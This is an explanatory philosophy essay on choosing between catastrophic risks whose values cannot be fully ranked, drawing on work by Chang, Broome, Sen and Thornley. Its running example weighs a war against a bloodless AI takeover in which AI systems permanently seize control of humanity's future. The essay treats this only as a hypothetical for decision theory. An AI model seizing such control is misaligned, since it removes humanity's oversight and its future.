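# How to choose between catastrophic risks when their values cannot be fully ranked

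## What it means for two catastrophes to be incomparable

Catastrophic risks are risks of disasters that would kill a large part of humanity or ruin its long-term prospects. Measures that reduce one such risk sometimes increase another, so someone has to decide which risk is worse. Suppose a government is choosing between two policies on advanced artificial intelligence. It can help impose a worldwide ban on further development, which risks a war that would kill two billion people, about a quarter of everyone alive, after which the survivors would rebuild. Or it can let development continue, which risks AI systems taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone. Suppose also that the two disasters are equally likely and the policies are otherwise alike. A careful official might well think neither policy is better, yet be unwilling to call them equally good.

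Philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Andersson and Herlitz point out in *Value Incommensurability* (2022) that many authors call such options "incommensurable" instead, and that some reserve "incomparable" for one particular explanation of how options can be related this way. Philosophers also disagree about why options might be related this way, whether any are, and what a rational agent may do when faced with them.

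### What each catastrophe destroys

The war in the example is a recoverable catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills very many people but after which survivors can rebuild civilization. Almost all of the loss is the lives of people now living. Extinction would kill all eight billion people now alive and also eliminate the long future that later generations would have had. An AI takeover is a lasting loss of human control over the future to AI systems. It may involve mass death, but in the bloodless version everyone now alive survives, perhaps even in comfort, and the loss is what humanity would otherwise have gone on to do. Lost potential is the value of the future that humanity loses, counted separately from the deaths of people now alive. How much potential is lost in a takeover depends partly on what the AI systems do with the world afterward, and the example assumes that most of it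 is lost.

Two of the three comparisons are easy because they don't require an exchange rate between deaths and lost potential. Extinction is worse than the war in both respects. It is also worse than the bloodless takeover, since it kills eight billion more people and preserves none of the potential, unless life under the AI systems would be worse than no life at all. Comparing the war with the takeover does require an exchange rate, because the war causes more deaths but the takeover destroys more potential.

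### Orderings and expected value

An ordering ranks options by the relation "at least as good as". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, use this relation to define the other comparisons. One option is better than another if it is at least as good as the other and the other is not at least as good as it. Two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other. An ordering is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. It is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. An incomplete ordering leaves some pairs unranked but can still rank many others. For example, it can rank extinction as worse than both the war and the takeover without ranking those two against each other.

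Calculating expected value takes more than a ranking of outcomes, because it involves multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. A one percent chance of two billion deaths comes to 20 million expected deaths. A one percent chance of losing the long-term future comes to a hundredth of the lost potential, which can't be compared with 20 million deaths until someone specifies how many present deaths that potential is equivalent to. If it is equivalent to ten billion, the policy that risks a takeover is worse, because its expected loss is equivalent to 100 million deaths rather than 20 million. If it is equivalent to half a billion, the same policy is better, because its expected loss is equivalent to only 5 million. Maximizing expected value therefore settles the choice only if there is a definite exchange rate, or at least a set of acceptable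 rates that all favor the same policy.

A person can refuse to trade one loss against the other and still be able to compare them. For example, someone might think that even the slightest loss of humanity's long-term future outweighs any number of present deaths. The philosopher James Griffin called this trumping and counted it as a kind of incommensurability. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) observes that trumping is compatible with a full ranking and even with precise measurement, so someone with this view would have no trouble making the government's choice.

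### Equality, ignorance and hard decisions

Equality is easy to mistake for incomparability because in both cases neither option is better. But equality is fragile, in that a slight change in the value of one option ends it. *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* (Elson, 2022) gives the example of a supermarket shelf with many cans of the same beans. The cans are equally good, but a dent in one makes it worse than the rest.

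Incomparability also differs from ignorance. *The Hardness of the Practical Might* (Tenenbaum 2024) describes a doctor with two patients and a drug that will save only one of them. The doctor's computers have been hacked and can't show which one, but knowing that would settle the choice. The government is missing many facts too, such as how long the survivors of a war would take to recover. It might also not know the correct ranking of the catastrophes, even after learning all the ordinary facts.

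A choice can be painful even when its options can be ranked. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, a patient must lose an arm to live, which is a dreadful decision with an obvious answer. In *Sophie's Choice*, a guard forces a mother to pick which of her two children will survive. The ranking may be clear there too, because the two outcomes may be equally bad. We therefore cannot infer from the horror of sacrificing two billion people alone whether that loss ranks above or below another.

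### The small-improvement test

Philosophers usually argue for incomparability by asking whether a small improvement to one of two options would make it better than the other. Versions of this test go back to decision theorists of the 1950s, but the best-known comes from Joseph Raz, who in 1986 considered a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be.

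To apply the test to the two catastrophes, let W be the war with two billion deaths, T the bloodless takeover, and W+ the same war with one more life saved.

1. Neither W nor T is better than the other.
2. W+ is better than W.
3. W+ is not better than T.

If W and T were equally good, then W+, which is better than W, would also be better than T, by transitivity. But by Premise 3, W+ is not better than T, so W and T are not equally good. By Premise 1, neither is better than the other, so W is not better than, worse than, or equally as good as T. A difference of one life in two billion is perhaps too small for anyone to feel, but the argument does not depend on the difference being that small. An official who hesitated over two billion deaths would probably still hesitate if the toll fell by a million, or 0.05%.

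Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a more abstract version of the argument that does not depend on a verdict about any particular pair. Her example adds dollars to a salary, but death tolls work equally well. We can hold the takeover fixed and vary the war's death toll. At a thousand deaths, the war is plainly the lesser disaster. If it kills almost everyone and leaves a small remnant to rebuild, many people would call it the greater one. (Those who think lost potential takes priority over deaths will disagree, so the argument won't work for them.) If the ordering is complete, then at some point between these tolls, one or two more deaths, out of billions, turn the war from the lesser disaster into the greater. Chang finds it implausible that so small a change could reverse the ranking of things that differ so much in kind.

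The test excludes equality if its premises are true, but they may not be. Epistemicists hold that there is a correct ranking and that we do not know it. Someone who did not know the ranking would react to the additional life exactly as the official does, because they would still not know which disaster is worse after learning that one is very slightly less bad than they had thought. The reaction is therefore at least as much evidence of uncertainty as of incomparability.

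Chang's main reply is that someone who has tasted both coffee and tea may judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. The drinker is not ignorant of some hidden fact, because they are the authority on how things taste to them. She adds the case of a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes, on positive grounds, that neither has shown more talent.

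These replies do not carry over easily to catastrophes, because nobody has that kind of authority over the value of a lost future or has studied a range of past examples. A more promising objection is that epistemicists need to explain what the missing knowledge would be. The official would still hesitate after learning how long the recovery would take, how the AI systems would behave and every other ordinary fact. What the official still didn't know would be a truth about value alone, and it is quite unclear what would count as discovering it.

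The other possibility that the test leaves open is vagueness. Elson uses the example that a woman who is determinately not tall is excluded from the tall people, while a woman who is not determinately tall may be a borderline case. The test's premises need the stronger kind of claim, that the war is determinately not better than the takeover. The official's hesitation may support only the weaker claim that the war is not determinately better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this criticism and concludes that the test cannot distinguish strict incomparability from indeterminacy in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good".

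### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz takes the test at face value. On his account the war and the takeover are strictly incomparable, meaning that neither is worse, they are not equally bad, and no fourth relation compares them. The most persuasive reason for this view is what Dorr and colleagues, who reject it, call the tradeoff argument. If the takeover were worse than the war, some particular exchange rate between deaths and lost potential would have to explain why, but nothing seems to make one rate correct and the neighboring rates mistaken. Derek Parfit reasoned in this way about pains that differ greatly in both length and intensity, as John Maynard Keynes had much earlier about the strength of evidence.

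Those who think that everything is comparable can reply that our failure to find the correct rate does not show that there is none. That reply is fair, but it relies heavily on a fact that nobody knows how to look for.

Chang agrees with Raz that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. They may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity, then imagines a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly less creative than the last in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. Similarly, a war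 with a thousand deaths is clearly less bad than a takeover, and adding deaths in small steps would show that a war with two billion deaths is comparable with a takeover too. If the small-improvement test has already excluded the three usual relations, a fourth must hold.

The ancient puzzle of the heap is a reason to be suspicious of Chang's argument. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's reasoning exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. A defender of complete comparability can add that the small-improvement test has the same weakness. On this view, the war stops being the lesser disaster somewhere along the series, and we mistake a vague boundary for a new relation.

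Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022) that incomparability is nothing more than a vague boundary between better and worse. If we compare a reddish orange with colors running from bluish purple to pure red, the purples are definitely less red than the orange and the pure reds are definitely redder, but for some colors in the middle it is indeterminate. Broome describes such cases using sharpenings, which are precise ways of drawing a vague boundary. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. For the two catastrophes, a sharpening would include an exact exchange rate between deaths and lost potential. Each sharpening gives a complete ranking, but the war is worse on some and the takeover is worse on others.

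Broome's best evidence for vagueness is that doubtful comparisons come in degrees. Suppose that a war with one billion deaths and a war with three billion deaths both fall in the doubtful zone. Surely the smaller war is closer to being a lesser disaster than the takeover. Vagueness explains this, because the smaller war is the lesser disaster on more of the sharpenings. On the strict view, the two wars have the same standing, since each is definitely neither better nor worse than the takeover. Broome allows that a believer in strict incomparability might account for these degrees by adding to the theory, and he calls the evidence inconclusive.

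Broome once made a bolder argument that vagueness and strict incomparability could not occur together. It relied on his "collapsing principle", which says that if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. Luke Elson's counterexample is a traveler who cares only about whether a country is large, and prefers those that are. France is a borderline case of a large country, and Ireland is definitely not large. The principle implies that France is definitely the better destination, but that could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now accepts the counterexample, though he still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, had already cast doubt on the argument with a formal model of value that allows both vagueness and incomparability.

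*Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (Chang 2022) gives the main objection to treating these cases as vague. When it is vague whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and that settles the question. But if a government stipulated that two billion deaths are worse than a takeover, the question would still be open. This seems right about catastrophes, where such a decree would look like an evasion. It may show only that more depends on what we call "better" than on whom we call "bald", since people act on their judgments of what is better, but a supporter of vagueness has to explain the difference.

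### The case that everything is comparable

Dorr and colleagues give a different defense of completeness, based on how comparative words behave. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better" sounds valid, and so does the same inference with "beautiful" or an invented adjective. Likewise, if the war is no worse than the takeover, it seems to follow that the takeover is at least as bad as the war. On Raz's view or Chang's, that premise would be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues argue that the simplest explanation of why such inferences sound valid is that they are valid, and that completeness, like transitivity, is part of the logic of comparatives. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) answers another set of arguments from Dorr and colleagues, which start from the principle that anything good is better than anything not good.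 Other critics argue against incompleteness using gambles with incomparable prizes, without relying on claims about language.

If the linguistic argument succeeds, it would show that one of the three relations holds between the war and the takeover, but not which one. Dorr and colleagues also accept that comparatives are often vague, so their conclusion allows that it may be indeterminate which disaster is worse. An official who accepted their argument would therefore still have no ranking to act on.

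### Choosing with an unfinished ranking

The natural rule for choosing well is to take an option that is at least as good as every other. If the two policies are incomparable, neither satisfies this rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what would justify a choice then depends on why we cannot rank the policies. If they are on a par, choosing either may be justified. If it is vague which is better, it may be equally vague which choice is justified. If we are merely ignorant, there may be a justified choice that we cannot identify. Strict incomparability is the most troubling case for Chang, who holds that a justified choice requires some positive relation between the options. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other available one.

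A choice between two options still deserves careful thought when we know they are incomparable. Tenenbaum imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues about early retirement and has found every time that retiring and staying on were incomparable. When her own turn comes, she can be practically certain that the same is true for her, yet it would be bizarre for her to pick one without thinking it over. The same must hold for a government with billions of lives at stake. But deliberation has to end at some point. Broome treats Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally attractive bales of hay, as an example of failed rationality. Unlike the ass, a government cannot avoid both options while it deliberates, because AI development either continues or does not, and the government is already running one of the two risks.

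## Imprecise valuations of deaths and lost potential

A government that cannot settle on one exchange rate between deaths and lost potential can still reason with several at once. A valuation is a precise way of scoring outcomes, including a definite exchange rate. To compare the war with the bloodless takeover, a valuation only has to specify w, the number of billions of present deaths that would be as bad as losing the long-term future. The war kills two billion people, so it is the lesser disaster if w is above 2 and the greater one if w is below 2. An official who finds both w = 1 and w = 5 acceptable has an imprecise valuation, which is a set of acceptable valuations rather than a single one.

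### One ordering from many valuations

The set produces an ordering by unanimity. Let U be the set of acceptable valuations, and let u(x) be the score of option x on valuation u, with higher scores for better options. Then:

x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

It follows that x is better than y if x scores at least as high on every valuation and higher on at least one. The two are equally good if their scores match on every valuation, and incomparable if x scores higher on some valuations and y on others. With w = 1 and w = 5 both in the set, the war and the takeover are incomparable. They remain incomparable if the war kills one person fewer, which is the pattern used to identify incomparability in the small-improvement test. A single valuation could not make them incomparable, because one of any two numbers is always at least as great as the other.

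The formula works whatever the reason for accepting several valuations. On Broome's account, they are ways of making a vague word precise. For an epistemicist, they are the valuations that might still be the correct one, which nobody knows. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, point out that the interpretation still affects what we may infer. Suppose we know only that neither of two policies is better than a third. If a complete ranking exists but we don't know it, the third policy must be at least as good as each of the other two, whereas if the ranking has gaps, the third may be incomparable with both.

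Aumann (1962) began the formal study of such orderings in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He looked for a single utility function that agrees with the ordering wherever the ordering ranks two options. (One of his theorems was false as first published, and his 1964 correction supplied the stronger assumptions it needed.) No option beats one that maximizes such a function. But the function ranks every pair, so we cannot use it to recover which pairs the original ordering left unranked, as Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*. If we knew only that the official's function used w = 5, we could not tell that the official also accepted w = 1.

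Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) solved this problem in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* by using a set of functions, as in the formula above. Their theorem concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and assumes that the ordering is transitive and that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Given a suitable space of outcomes, such an ordering can be represented by a set of continuous utility functions if and only if it satisfies two further conditions.

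The first condition is independence. If one lottery is at least as good as another, it must remain at least as good when we mix each of them with a third lottery in the same proportions. For example, if the takeover is at least as good as extinction, a coin toss between the takeover and the war must be at least as good as a coin toss between extinction and the war.

The second is continuity. If every lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence must be at least as good as the limit of the second. This excludes trumping, since someone who gives the long-term future absolute priority prefers the certainty of a war to any chance of a takeover, however small. As that chance approaches zero, continuity implies that the certainty of a war would have to be at least as good as no disaster at all.

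The space of outcomes must also be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its limits. A space that combines death tolls from zero to eight billion with any share of humanity's potential, from none to all, meets this condition. Dubra and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to spaces that aren't compact, such as those where futures could become better without limit.

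They also showed that two sets of valuations represent the same ordering if and only if they differ only by rescaling, adding constants, averaging valuations and taking limits. For example, if w = 0 and w = 50 are both acceptable, adding the weights between them, which are averages of the two, does not change the ordering, because any policy that does at least as well as another at both ends also does so in between. Replacing 50 with 40 does change the ordering.

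At w = 0, two policies with equal deaths but different risks to the long-term future score the same, although the safer one is better on the whole ordering. Someone who maximizes only at w = 0 might therefore choose the worse policy. Evren characterizes the orderings that we can represent without such valuations, which here would mean excluding w = 0 from the range.

### Whether future lives count

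The widest disagreement about w concerns the people who would never exist if humanity lost its future. On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, so extinction loses the welfare of all later generations. Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* uses Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 future people. If losing each of those lives counted as much as one present death, w would be ten million. On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot be worse off, which suggests a w close to zero.

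Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, examines a related view, the procreation asymmetry. It holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. An argument of Broome's shows that a good future life cannot have a value of exactly zero on this view. Suppose Afryea is alive at welfare level 5, and we could add Beom-seok at level 5 or 6. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, they would be equally good. But the second is better, since it is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. Supporters of the asymmetry therefore do better to say that the world with Beom-seok is incomparable with the world without him.

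This makes the neutrality of new lives "greedy", in Broome's word, because it can cancel real gains and losses. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the first, Afryea lives alone at level 5. In the second, Afryea is at 6 and Beom-seok at 1. In the third, both are at 5. The third is better than the second, since its total welfare is higher and equally distributed. But the third is not better than the first, because it only adds a life. The second therefore cannot be better than the first, even though Afryea gains and Beom-seok has a life worth living. Mogensen infers that people who accept the asymmetry may struggle to show that humanity's survival is better than its extinction, even if every future life is good and there are other reasons to want humanity to continue. Starting from a person-affecting view may therefore lead to a wide range for w rather than a low number.

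Being torn between these views does not by itself make a valuation imprecise. An official who can give each view a probability and put the views' scores on a common scale can average the scores into a single w. A range is appropriate only if there is no common scale or no single set of probabilities.

### Critical ranges

The total view implies that, for any number of wonderful lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. Critical-level views avoid this by subtracting a fixed amount q from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life improves the world only if its welfare is above q. Critical-range views use a range of values for q, and count one population as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good for every value in the range. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, illustrates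 these views with a range from 0 to 4.

On that range, adding one future life at welfare 10 contributes 10 if q is 0 and 6 if q is 4, so it makes the world better. Adding a life at −1 contributes between −1 and −5, so it makes the world worse. Adding a life at 2 contributes 2 at one end of the range and −2 at the other, so the worlds with and without it are incomparable.

A life at exactly 4 contributes 4 at one end of the range and nothing at the other. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, show that whether adding this life is an improvement depends on a detail in the definition of "better" that earlier authors often overlooked. If x is better than y whenever it scores at least as high at every level and higher at some, adding the life is an improvement. If x must score strictly higher at every level, the worlds with and without the life are incomparable.

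The same calculation works for a whole future. With 10^16 people at an average welfare of 10, the lost potential is between 6 × 10^16 and 10 × 10^16, which is imprecise but certainly large. With an average welfare of 3, it is between −1 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^16, so losing that future is not clearly a loss.

A critical range can also affect practical choices when average welfare is high. Thornley compares two ways of spending £1 billion. One cuts the risk of extinction this century from 10% to 9.9%, and the other raises the average welfare of future people from 10 to 10.01. (The paper gives the reduced risk as 9.99%, but its calculation uses 9.9%, and the result depends on that figure.) If q is 0, the expected values are 9.01 × 10^16 for reducing the risk and 9.009 × 10^16 for improving the future. If q is 4, they are 5.406 × 10^16 and 5.409 × 10^16. The order reverses, so the two donations are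 incomparable on the critical-range view.

### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley does not accept critical-range views, partly because greedy neutrality is hard to limit. On these views, lives containing nothing good or bad, or even a little happiness and nothing bad, can be greedily neutral, so that enough of them could stop a wonderful world from being better than an awful one. Critical-range views also fail to explain why two populations of the same size might be incomparable, since they subtract the same total from both and leave the difference between them fixed.

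Thornley's alternative places the imprecision in the exchange rates between different goods and bads. In the simplest version, the value of a life is its quantity of happiness multiplied by a weight r, minus its quantity of suffering multiplied by 1 − r. Suppose r may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A life with 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering is then worth 1 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end, while a life with 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering is worth 0.4 at the lower end and 3.6 at the upper end, so neither life is better than the other. A life with only happiness is good at every r, so it cannot cancel anything good. But a life with 8 of happiness and 7 of suffering is worth −1 at the lower end and 2 at the upper end.

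This plausibly explains why w might be imprecise even if everyone agreed about how much future people matter morally. Whether a turbulent future is worth having would depend on how much happiness outweighs a given amount of suffering, and there may be no exact answer. The same reasoning applies to comparing deaths with lost potential, since these are also two kinds of loss with no obvious exchange rate between them.

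### How good the surviving future would be

The size of the loss also depends on what humanity would have done with its future, and on what replaces it. Mogensen notes that even Derek Parfit, who leaned toward optimism, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against the assumption that futures are almost always either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. For example, society under a permanent dictator could be anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. A policy that prevents extinction might therefore make the surviving future worse. In another of the paper's examples, a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but lowers the value of the future by 5%, so expected value falls overall.

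Futures under AI control also vary in value. After a takeover, AIs could keep humans alive, much as humans conserve giant pandas, in a world of almost no value. But AI-run worlds might also contain many digital minds whose lives matter. Mogensen discusses Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy of emulated human minds, in which copies that last only minutes or hours do most of the work. On critical-level views with a high enough q, each of these brief lives is a loss, so this future is a moral catastrophe, while on the total view it might be very good. If an AI-run future kept 60% of the value humanity would have achieved, a takeover would destroy only 40% of it, and a w of 50 would fall to 20. If the AI-run future were better than ours, w would be negative.

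Some of this doubt is ordinary uncertainty. Someone who thinks w is equally likely to be 0 or 40, depending on how the future would turn out, can use the average, 20, and their valuation is still precise. The valuation becomes imprecise when there is no single acceptable way to value a given future.

### A worked example

Consider five policies on advanced AI. Proceed means continuing development with safeguards. Delay means a long international pause, and Short delay a brief one. Proceed without safeguards explains itself. In an Arms race, rival states rush to build the most powerful systems first. The expected loss of each policy is:

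D + wP

Here D is the expected number of present deaths in billions, and P is the chance of losing the long-term future. Extinction adds to both terms because it would kill all eight billion people and end the long-term future. The 1.0 billion expected deaths under Proceed could come from a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a recoverable catastrophe that kills two billion. Delay has a higher D because enforcing a pause could start a war and medical advances might arrive later. All these numbers, including the range of 0 to 50 for w, are stipulated to keep the arithmetic simple and are not forecasts.

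| Policy | Expected loss | w = 0 | w = 10 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1.0 + 0.10w | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Delay | 1.5 + 0.05w | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Short delay | 1.3 + 0.08w | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Proceed without safeguards | 1.2 + 0.15w | 1.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Arms race | 5 + 0.20w | 5.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |

A weight of 0 means that only present deaths matter, while a weight of 8 means that losing the future is as bad as the death of everyone now alive. The range of weights leaves out some serious views. Its upper end is far below the ten million that the total view could support, and its lower end excludes the view that losing the future would be good.

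Each valuation scores a policy by minus its expected loss. Choosing Delay instead of Proceed adds 0.5 billion expected deaths and reduces the chance of losing the future by five percentage points. The two policies therefore tie when the weight on losing the future is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. Proceed has the smaller expected loss at weights below 10, and Delay does at weights above 10. The range here includes weights on both sides of 10, so the two policies are incomparable.

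A small improvement does not change this. If Delay caused ten million fewer expected deaths, the point at which the two options tie would move only from 10 to 9.8. But if the range stopped at exactly 10, Proceed would be better, because it would do at least as well as Delay at every value in the range and strictly better below 10.

Other comparisons do not depend on w. The Arms race is worse than each of the other policies because it leads to more expected deaths and a greater chance of losing the future. For the same reason, Proceed without safeguards is worse than Proceed. The incomplete ordering therefore narrows the choice to Proceed, Delay and Short delay, but the government still needs a rule for choosing among them.

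### Imprecise values and imprecise probabilities

The example uses exact probabilities, but the evidence about advanced AI may not justify them. If the evidence does not single out one probability assignment, several can be used together as a set of probabilities. Evren distinguishes indecision about beliefs, which the economist Truman Bewley studied, from indecision about tastes, which a set of valuations represents. Either kind of indecision can make two policies incomparable.

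Suppose Delay always halves p, the chance of losing the future under Proceed. With expected deaths held fixed, the expected losses are 1.0 + pw under Proceed and 1.5 + pw/2 under Delay, so Delay is better exactly when pw is greater than 1. If w is precisely 10 but p could be anything from 5% to 20%, pw runs from 0.5 to 2 and the policies are incomparable. If p is precisely 10% but w could be anything from 5 to 20, pw has the same range and the policies are again incomparable. If both are imprecise, pw runs from 0.25 to 4.

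The two kinds of imprecision have the same effect on this comparison but require different responses. Better evidence about how AI systems behave could narrow the range for p, but no experiment would reveal the correct rate between deaths and lost potential. When both kinds are present, we can use a set of pairs, each with one probability assignment and one valuation, and count a policy as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every pair. Cailloux and Destercke cite work by Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni that represents incomplete orderings this way. Pairs can also represent a connection between the two quantities, which may exist here. The AI systems most likely to seize control might be the ones that would build the worst futures, in which case a high p should be paired with a high w.

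### Are the ends of the range arbitrary?

The case for a range began with the objection that no single exchange rate is correct, but a critic can make the same objection to the ends of the range. If nothing makes 10 the right weight rather than 11, it is hard to see what makes 50 the right upper limit rather than 51. Population ethics has faced this problem too. Bossert and colleagues recount that Broome objected in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson responded by replacing the level with an interval, but both ends of an interval also need to be justified.

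Fairly weak assumptions imply that a bounded range exists, but not where it lies. Bossert and colleagues prove this for critical ranges. They assume a transitive ordering on which making people better off always makes the outcome at least as good. They also assume that adding a sufficiently good life always leaves the world at least as good as before, and that not adding a sufficiently bad life is always at least as good as adding it. Under these assumptions, if adding a life produces incomparability at two welfare levels, all the levels at which it does so form a bounded interval.

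We can set bounds on w in a similar way. Anyone who thinks that losing the future is not a benefit will set w to at least 0. Anyone who would never accept a billion additional deaths to reduce the chance of losing the future by less than two percentage points will set it to at most 50. An official can examine such a judgment more easily than a bare number, but may still be unable to say why the threshold is 2 points rather than 1.9.

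The uniqueness result of Dubra and colleagues also helps, because it implies that the ordering determines the ends of the range. An official who could say which trades are acceptable in every possible case would already have fixed those ends. The problem remains, though, because the ordering itself then contains a sharp boundary between trades that are comparable and trades that are not.

Such boundaries can have strange effects. On a critical range from 0 to 4, a life at 4.01 adds value even if q is 4, but a life at 3.99 then subtracts value. So no number of lives at 3.99 can be better than a single life at 4.01. Thornley thinks such a jump is harmless in itself but implausible in some places. For example, on some critical ranges, no number of lives with one second of happiness each would be better than a single life with two seconds.

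One could reply that the ends of the range of acceptable values for w are vague. Rabinowicz showed with a formal model that incomparability and vagueness can occur together, so there may be no exact point at which w becomes too high. It would then sometimes be vague whether two policies are comparable. That seems acceptable, since we have no reason to expect a sharp boundary there.

A more persuasive reply is that mistakes about the ends of a range usually do less damage than mistakes about a single weight. If an official uses one weight and raises it from 9 to 11, the ranking of Proceed above Delay reverses. If the official uses a range that starts at 0 and raises its upper end from 9 to 11, Proceed goes from being better than Delay to being incomparable with it. Moving the upper end from 50 to 40, or to ten million, doesn't change the ordering, because no two of the five policies tie at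 any weight above 15. This reply defends only the ordering. The objection is stronger against a rule that compares the policies' worst scores, because that rule uses the values at the ends directly.

The critic might suggest removing the upper end and accepting every weight from 0 upward. One policy would then be at least as good as another only if it caused no more expected deaths and no greater chance of losing the future. The five policies would keep the same ordering, but other verdicts would be hard to accept. For example, a policy that killed three billion people to reduce the chance of losing the future by one in a million would be incomparable with doing nothing. At the weight of ten million that the total view could support, it would be better than doing nothing. An official who thinks this policy is plainly worse than doing nothing must put the upper end at three million or below,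 and can be confident of that without knowing exactly where the upper end lies.

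## Rules that eliminate options: interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

None of Proceed, Delay and Short delay is at least as good as both of the others, so an official who insists on choosing the best policy will not find one. Sen (2016) argues in *Reason and Justice* that this standard is too demanding. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other available option, from a maximal option, which is not worse than any of them. Every optimal option is maximal. If the ordering is complete and transitive, every maximal option is also optimal. If the ordering is incomplete, there may be several maximal options and no optimal one.

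Sen's example resembles the choice between the war and the takeover. A terrorist group threatens to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent only one of the two attacks. After thinking as hard as he can, he may conclude that neither saving the city nor saving the people is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs. For example, he would let Nineveh fall rather than the whole of Syria. Sen holds that Ashraf may reasonably prevent either attack, but may not choose an option that is worse than both.

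Ashraf's ranking is still incomplete after he has finished reasoning. Sen calls this "assertive" incompleteness. In "tentative" incompleteness, more information or more thought might still produce a ranking. A government choosing an AI policy probably faces both kinds. Sen thinks that advising someone to find out more doesn't help if they have to act now, and that choosing a maximal option is reasonable in either case.

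Sen also retells the story of Buridan's ass, but supposes that the ass cannot rank the two bales of hay, whereas in the usual version they are equally good. In Sen's version, neither bale is optimal, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal, because it is worse than eating from either bale. Sen concludes that the ass should take one of the bales rather than wait for an optimal option.

*Optimization and Beyond* (2024) quotes that line and rejects the argument. It argues that because starving would be so terrible, there is reason to regard the bales as equally good, which would make each of them optimal. This reply seems weak. Both bales can be better than a third option, starving, without being equal to each other. If they were equal, adding a mouthful of hay to one would make it better than the other, but an ass that could not rank the bales before would probably still be unable to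 rank them.

The paper's other objection uses *Sophie's Choice*. If the mother's two options are unranked, both are maximal, so Sen's view implies that she has a justified choice. The paper rejects this as implausible and concludes that a choice is not justified merely because nothing else is better. It also gives a formal argument with the premise that in some situations no available choice is justified. But a transitive ordering of finitely many options always has a maximal option, so anyone who accepts Sen's view of such orderings already rejects that premise. The example also doesn't count against Sen's view any more than against the usual one. If the two deaths are equally bad, both options are optimal, and the choice is just as terrible. Sophie has no reason to pick one child over the other, but either choice could still be permissible.

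### Three rules

Sen's distinction leads to a rule for choosing with an imprecise valuation: an option is excluded only if another one is better. Of the two other common rules, one excludes fewer options and the other excludes more. Let A be the set of available options and U the set of acceptable valuations, with u(x) the score of option x on valuation u.

- Interval dominance excludes x if the lowest score of some y in A is above the highest score of x. In symbols, min u(y) > max u(x), where the minimum and maximum are over all u in U.
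- Maximality excludes x if some y in A is better than x, so that u(y) ≥ u(x) for every u in U and u(y) > u(x) for at least one.
- E-admissibility excludes x unless there is some u in U such that u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in A.

Sen and the philosopher H. Herzberger developed maximality for incomplete rankings in the early 1970s, and the statistician Peter Walley applied it to sets of probabilities in a 1991 book, so *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021) calls the rule "Walley–Sen maximality". The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he calls an option V-admissible if it is best on at least one permissible valuation. When the valuations are expected utilities, as in the AI example, he calls such an option E-admissible.

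In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley discusses the philosopher Henry Kyburg's version of interval dominance, on which people should choose an option whose worst score is at least as high as the best score of every other option. Usually no such option exists, so Bradley uses the idea only to eliminate options.

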